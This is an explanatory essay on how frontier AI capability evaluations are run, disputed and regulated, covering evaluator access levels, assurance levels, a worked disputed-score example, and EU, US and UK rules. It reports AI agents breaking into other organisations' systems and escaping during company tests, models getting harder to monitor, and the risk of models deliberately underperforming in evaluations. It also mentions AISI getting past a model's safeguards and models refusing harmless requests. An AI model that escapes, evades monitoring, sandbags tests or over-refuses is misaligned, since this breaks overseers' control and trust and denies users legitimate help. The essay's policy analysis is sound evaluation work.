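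Anthropic wants measurement specialists to design tests with experts on the harm in question. According to Ryan, it also recommends checking automatic graders against human experts, and testing long conversations because people often extract harmful information step by step. Developers should report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can reproduce the results.

It also recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. A looks safer if the report gives only the refusals of harmful requests. Giving both numbers shows that A's three extra refusals of harmful requests come with 27 extra refusals of harmless ones. Readers can still disagree about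 whether that is worth it, and the answer should probably be different for requests about growing a virus than for requests about medicine doses.

### Access and assurance

Evaluators can't make much use of a good method without access to the model. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the assessment being done. But developers aren't obliged to provide that access, or enough time, just because an evaluator has adopted the standard.

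"Sufficient" is also vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that existing frameworks don't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They propose three levels of access, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

At the first level, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but gets little other information. At the second, the evaluator also sees some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and learns a substantial amount about how the developer built and tested it. At the third, the evaluator can examine the model's internals fully and train it further. Charnock and colleagues think the first level might suit a minor update and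 the third a model with much greater capabilities. More access reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability but also lets the evaluator learn trade secrets. Even the word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The first two resemble the auditor's choice between testing the company's process and making an independent estimate. For repeat tests, the Forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, which is sensible because an error in those results could change a decision.

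The Forum describes what its members do or have considered, and explicitly sets no standards. It wants assessors to get the minimum information necessary, whereas the evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked for the same access that senior employees have. Both principles sound reasonable, though evaluators often cannot tell which information is necessary until they have seen it.

Brundage and colleagues approach the problem from the reader's side. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

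| Level | Typical length | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
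| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

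These levels are separate from the three levels of access. An evaluator could have full access to one model's internals and still know nothing about the developer's other models or whether the developer follows its own release rules. That would be the highest level of access but far from AAL-3, where everything the company does is open to examination. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are hard to place for the same reason. Apollo's access to training records exceeds what AAL-1 requires, but AAL-2 includes interviews with staff across safety, security, policy and product, and Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI approves.

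The levels can help readers weigh conflicting reports. If an AAL-1 assessment finds no sign of a secret model and an employee says there is one, the assessment is hardly evidence against the employee's claim, because it could not have detected concealment.

### One disputed result

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, and human experts average 50%. A developer reports that its new model scored 44% and concludes that the model can't give novices meaningful help. An outside evaluator reports a score of 61% for the same model and concludes that it can. Both parties then agree to apply the written standards.

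| Step | Rule | Developer's score | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | | 44% | 61% |
| Account for refusals | OpenAI: report how many answers refusals spoiled | 49% | 61% |
| Use one grader | International Network: same criteria and graders for all answers | 49% | 58% |
| Report on questions not used for tuning | International Network: keep the sets separate | 49% | 54% |

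The developer had left its filters on, and the model refused 20 questions. With the filters off, the model answered 10 of them correctly, which raised the developer's score by 5 points. The parties also agreed on one grader and checked it against human experts. It rejected 6 answers that the evaluator's grader had accepted, which lowered the evaluator's score by 3 points. The expert check was necessary because the network's rule requires one grader for both sets of answers but doesn't establish which grader is right.

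The remaining difference is that the evaluator let the model search the scientific literature and gave it a larger budget. The developer's claim is about what the model can do, so the evaluator's set-up is the appropriate one under OpenAI's rule, provided novices would have the same tools. The parties would probably agree about the search but might argue about the budget.

The last step is difficult because the evaluator refined its prompts on all 200 questions, leaving none for a fair final score. It writes 50 new ones of similar difficulty, and the model gets 27 right, or 54%. The standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 68%, which includes both the experts' 50% and the developer's 49%. The rule removes a bias, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model is better than the experts. For a score of 54% to be two standard errors above 50%,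 the evaluator would need about 620 new questions.

Even with 620 questions, the parties could disagree about what the score means. The network's guide excludes interpretation. STREAM would have required the developer to publish what result would change its conclusion, and a commitment such as "above 50% in any credible set-up" would have narrowed the disagreement considerably. But STREAM doesn't specify where the developer should set that threshold, or whether outperforming experts on written questions means that a novice could grow a virus. It does ask the developer to describe notable disagreements, so the report would at least include the evaluator's view. None of the documents gives anyone the authority to choose between the two conclusions.

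### Should outsiders do all the measuring?

A more radical remedy would be to have developers submit their models to an independent laboratory and count only the laboratory's score. This would end disputes over differences between developers' and evaluators' scores. It would also be a considerable change, since much testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

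Brundage and colleagues propose a partial solution. They want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and to use secure test environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests. They cite regulators' test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions as precedents.

But complete separation has serious drawbacks. Developers need test results during training, long before a model is ready to submit. They also know best how to get good performance out of it. If a low score on a dangerous capability meant fewer restrictions, a developer would have a reason to keep that knowledge from the laboratory. If only one laboratory tested the model, it could also make a mistake like Singapore's in the first joint exercise without anyone noticing. It would be better to base decisions on an outsider's score but still require developers to publish their own, so that a large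 gap prompts somebody to look for the cause.

### The risk of standardizing too early

Critics worry that early standards will lock in immature methods, and the history of token budgets supports them. Judging by AISI's time-horizon estimates, a standard that fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens would have produced results that were comparable and reproducible but badly misleading, and the error would have grown with each generation of models. Developers could also have pointed to their compliance with the standard.

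NIST has taken this objection seriously in a separate project, an outline for a broad standard on testing and evaluating AI of all kinds. Because evaluation methods are still changing, NIST doesn't plan to recommend specific ones or settle technical details. It intends to hand its draft to the international standards process and stop maintaining it. But a framework general enough to last may be too general to settle a dispute about a harness. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, asked for an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, where more specific practices could go.

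The objection applies much less to rules about disclosure. If token budgets grow a hundredfold, a requirement to use 2.5 million tokens will no longer be useful, but a requirement to state the budget will be. Requirements to keep logs, separate tuning questions from reported ones and announce in advance what result would change a conclusion will also remain useful. Standards bodies could make these rules firm now and leave harnesses, budgets and benchmarks to guidance that they revise often.

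Old and new results can remain comparable when the guidance is revised. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different software for Time Horizon 1.1, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. A standard could require anyone who changes a method to do the same, and to test enough models both ways to show how much of a new score comes from the change.

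## What laws require and who decides when assessments conflict

A law, unlike a voluntary standard, can give somebody the authority to decide between conflicting assessments. Most rules now in force or under discussion don't give anyone that authority. The table shows who has to test under each rule and how, who checks, and whose view prevails when assessments differ.

| Rules | Who must test | Method | Who checks | Whose view prevails |
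|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | State of the art, no named benchmark | European Commission | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| CAISI agreements (US) | Nobody | CAISI's choice | CAISI | The developer |
| White House Accord (US) | Six companies, by promise | Left to the company and its auditor | External auditor or evaluator | The company's board |
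| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | The developer's own framework | Independent auditor, from 2028 | State attorney general and courts, on compliance only |
| California and New York frontier laws | Large developers | The developer's own framework | No required auditor | State authorities and courts, on compliance only |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Very large developers | Left to the verifier | Licensed verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
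| UK agreements | Nobody | AISI's choice | AISI | The developer |

### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest testing duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The European Commission can designate other models, based partly on capability evaluations, so whether these duties apply may depend on a disputed test result.

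Developers of such models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must document their attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't specify a benchmark, a harness or a passing score. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it another way.

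The Code calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A hacking test with a wrong file name in its instructions lacks internal validity, and one that stops after 1 million tokens lacks external validity if real attackers would use 20 million. A result is reproducible if another team with the same code, data and settings gets a consistent result. The Code also calls for developers to elicit the model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

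Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatories looked early and found nobody qualified. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. This partly addresses Bucknall and colleagues' complaint that evaluators have to reveal their secret tests to the developer.

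ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. But the explicit requirement is in the Code, and the Act's article on these models doesn't mention outside evaluators. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

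Under the Code, each developer also defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's review. A developer and a government tester could both follow the Code's testing rules and still disagree about what score is too high.

### How the Commission can run its own test

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A dispute about a model's capabilities could go through six steps.

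1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and other information. It can also hold a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It needs one of two grounds, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces from the Act. Either the information it requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts.

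3. The Commission requests access to the model. It has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

4. The Commission or experts it appoints run the tests.

5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold another structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

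6. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since August 10, sets the rules for the third and fourth steps. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also inspect and change the system's state during a test. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that the connection isn't too slow to be useful. On paper, this is much more access than any embedded evaluator is publicly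 known to have received.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This keeps secret questions from the developer, but it also makes differing scores harder to reconcile, because the developer has no transcripts of those tests and would have to rely on the Commission's file. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and every document cited in them, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can normally see the unredacted file, but not the Commission's internal documents. They could compare the two sets of runs task by task only if the Commission treated its transcripts as evidence rather than internal papers.

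When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against many of the most experienced people, since outside evaluators usually gain experience by working with developers, but they don't automatically disqualify anyone. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent, and the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

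The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting annexes. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can act before this process ends. If it finds, on a first look, that the developer has broken the law, it can order interim measures to prevent serious damage, including keeping a model off the market. This may be its most important power in a dispute about a model that is about to be released.

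The regulation doesn't prescribe a test method for the Commission, just as the Act doesn't prescribe one for developers. It also doesn't specify how large a difference between two scores must be to matter, or how certain the Commission must be that a model has passed a threshold.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

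On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

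In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of the Commission using its power to evaluate a model. It is still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

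Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during the companies' own tests. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly. The companies could challenge that reading in court, so the first important ruling on these powers may concern when the Act applies and leave open how to weigh conflicting test results.

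### American agreements, promises and audits

Under its voluntary agreements with American developers, CAISI chooses its own methods and can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but the agreements don't give it the power to stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to the AP report in Newsday. The framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't know which methods the framework prescribes, if any, or what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

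The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 is also voluntary. Executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the work and make sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a test method, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. If the auditor and the internal team reach different conclusions, both report to the committee, which is part of the company. The committee may be more willing than management to accept bad news, but no outsider can overrule it.

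Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

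Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit slightly differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* has auditors examining a model's risks and mitigations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The quoted wording is the better guide, and it makes the audit mainly a check on whether the developer did what it had promised. Nothing in the quoted words requires the auditor to run the model. The reference to generally accepted standards doesn't supply a test method either. Financial auditors have had generations to agree on such standards, but AI evaluators still disagree about how many tokens a model should be allowed to use in a test.

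California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and both let the developer choose the tests.

Two other Californian proposals concern those who assess AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. Each body would propose its own approach to auditing. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. It would determine who may call themselves an auditor, but would not set methods for measuring a model's capabilities, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack.

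The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further than Illinois law. Every very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). It could therefore object to a framework even if the developer had followed it perfectly, which an Illinois auditor may not be able to do. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The bill doesn't prescribe a test method. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require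 independent audits of AI models*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no step after the bill went to committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled House. If it passed, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the first Illinois audit might never take place.

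### Agreements in the UK

No British law requires a developer to let AISI test a frontier model, so AISI relies on agreements with the companies. It selects its own tests and can report its findings to the developer and to ministers, but the developer decides whether to release the model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI got past them, so an institute can get a developer to change its safeguards without legal powers. But AISI had no right to demand another version when a configuration problem kept it from verifying the final safeguards.

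### One disputed result in Brussels and Illinois

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add stronger safeguards before releasing a model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Its model solves 35 in the developer's tests, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. A European government's testing institute then runs the same tasks, and the model solves 58.

In the EU, the institute's score has no legal force by itself, but the AI Office can ask the developer for its logs and settings. These show that the developer stopped each attempt at 1 million tokens, while the institute allowed 20 million. The AI Office then tests the model itself, on the ground that it is investigating a systemic risk, and gets 36% with the 1-million-token limit and 55% with the 20-million-token limit. The developer's score was accurate, and everyone now agrees that the different token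 limits caused the gap.

The AI Office and the developer still disagree about which score counts. Under the Code, developers should match what realistic attackers could do, so the AI Office argues that a criminal group would pay for 20 million tokens. The developer replies that few groups would, and that a score of 55% isn't clearly above the threshold. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 45% to 65%.

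The Commission must now decide whether the developer broke the law by testing with too small a token budget, and whether the model poses a serious and substantiated risk. If 1 million tokens was normal practice when the developer ran the tests, it could escape a fine for its testing but might still have to add safeguards if the Commission finds such a risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the true figure is above 50%, because a serious concern doesn't require certainty.

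A deal is the most likely outcome. In a structured dialogue, the developer might commit to stronger cyber safeguards and to testing future models with 20 million tokens, and the Commission could make both commitments binding. If the developer refused and also ignored an order to add safeguards, the Commission could fine it up to €1.2 billion on a turnover of €40 billion. The developer could go to court, but EU judges usually defer to some extent to regulators on complex technical assessments. They would therefore probably uphold the Commission's choice of token budget unless it was plainly unreasonable.

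In Illinois, the same dispute would first reach an auditor, possibly months after the release. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor asks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. If the developer committed in its framework to running the 100 tasks with 1 million tokens each, it has done that, and the institute's 58% doesn't show a violation, though the auditor could recommend a larger token budget. If the developer promised to test as a well-funded attacker would, its 35% result could be evidence of non-compliance.

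A developer that promises less therefore faces less legal risk in Illinois, at least until someone objects to the framework itself. The public might not learn much about the dispute, because the developer only has to publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving the audit. The attorney general could sue over a violation, and a court would then decide whether the developer had kept its promises, but neither would have to decide what the model can do.

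### Flexible duties or prescribed methods

The FRONTIER Act's supporters think lawmakers should avoid writing test methods into statutes. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for having licensed verifiers judge whether a framework is adequate, because capabilities and best practices change. Fathom, which promotes this model of oversight, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice.

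The first argument is strong. A fixed token budget would go out of date in a statute as it would in a voluntary standard, and amending a law can take years. Companies can also prepare for a fixed test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it.

The argument from competition is weaker because a developer that can choose and pay its verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for the credit rating they wanted. Revoking licences helps only if someone discovers the bad work, and a verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous model may go years without a catastrophe exposing the mistake. The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself to find such mistakes before they cause harm.

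Prescribed methods also have advantages. A developer knows in advance what it has to do, scores from different companies are comparable, and a regulator can prove a violation by pointing to the test that the developer skipped or changed. Under a flexible duty such as "state of the art", a company can have its own expert defend almost any choice that looks reasonable. A related problem, according to the open letter that Uuk describes, is that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter's signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and computing use.

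Flexible duties are better for benchmarks, harnesses and budgets, but only if a public body can rerun the tests. A law could leave these choices open and still specify who chooses the conditions for a deciding test when the developer and a government tester disagree, much as a commercial contract names the expert who will set a disputed price. In the EU, the Commission can in effect choose those conditions by running its own evaluation, but the Illinois law gives no one that role.
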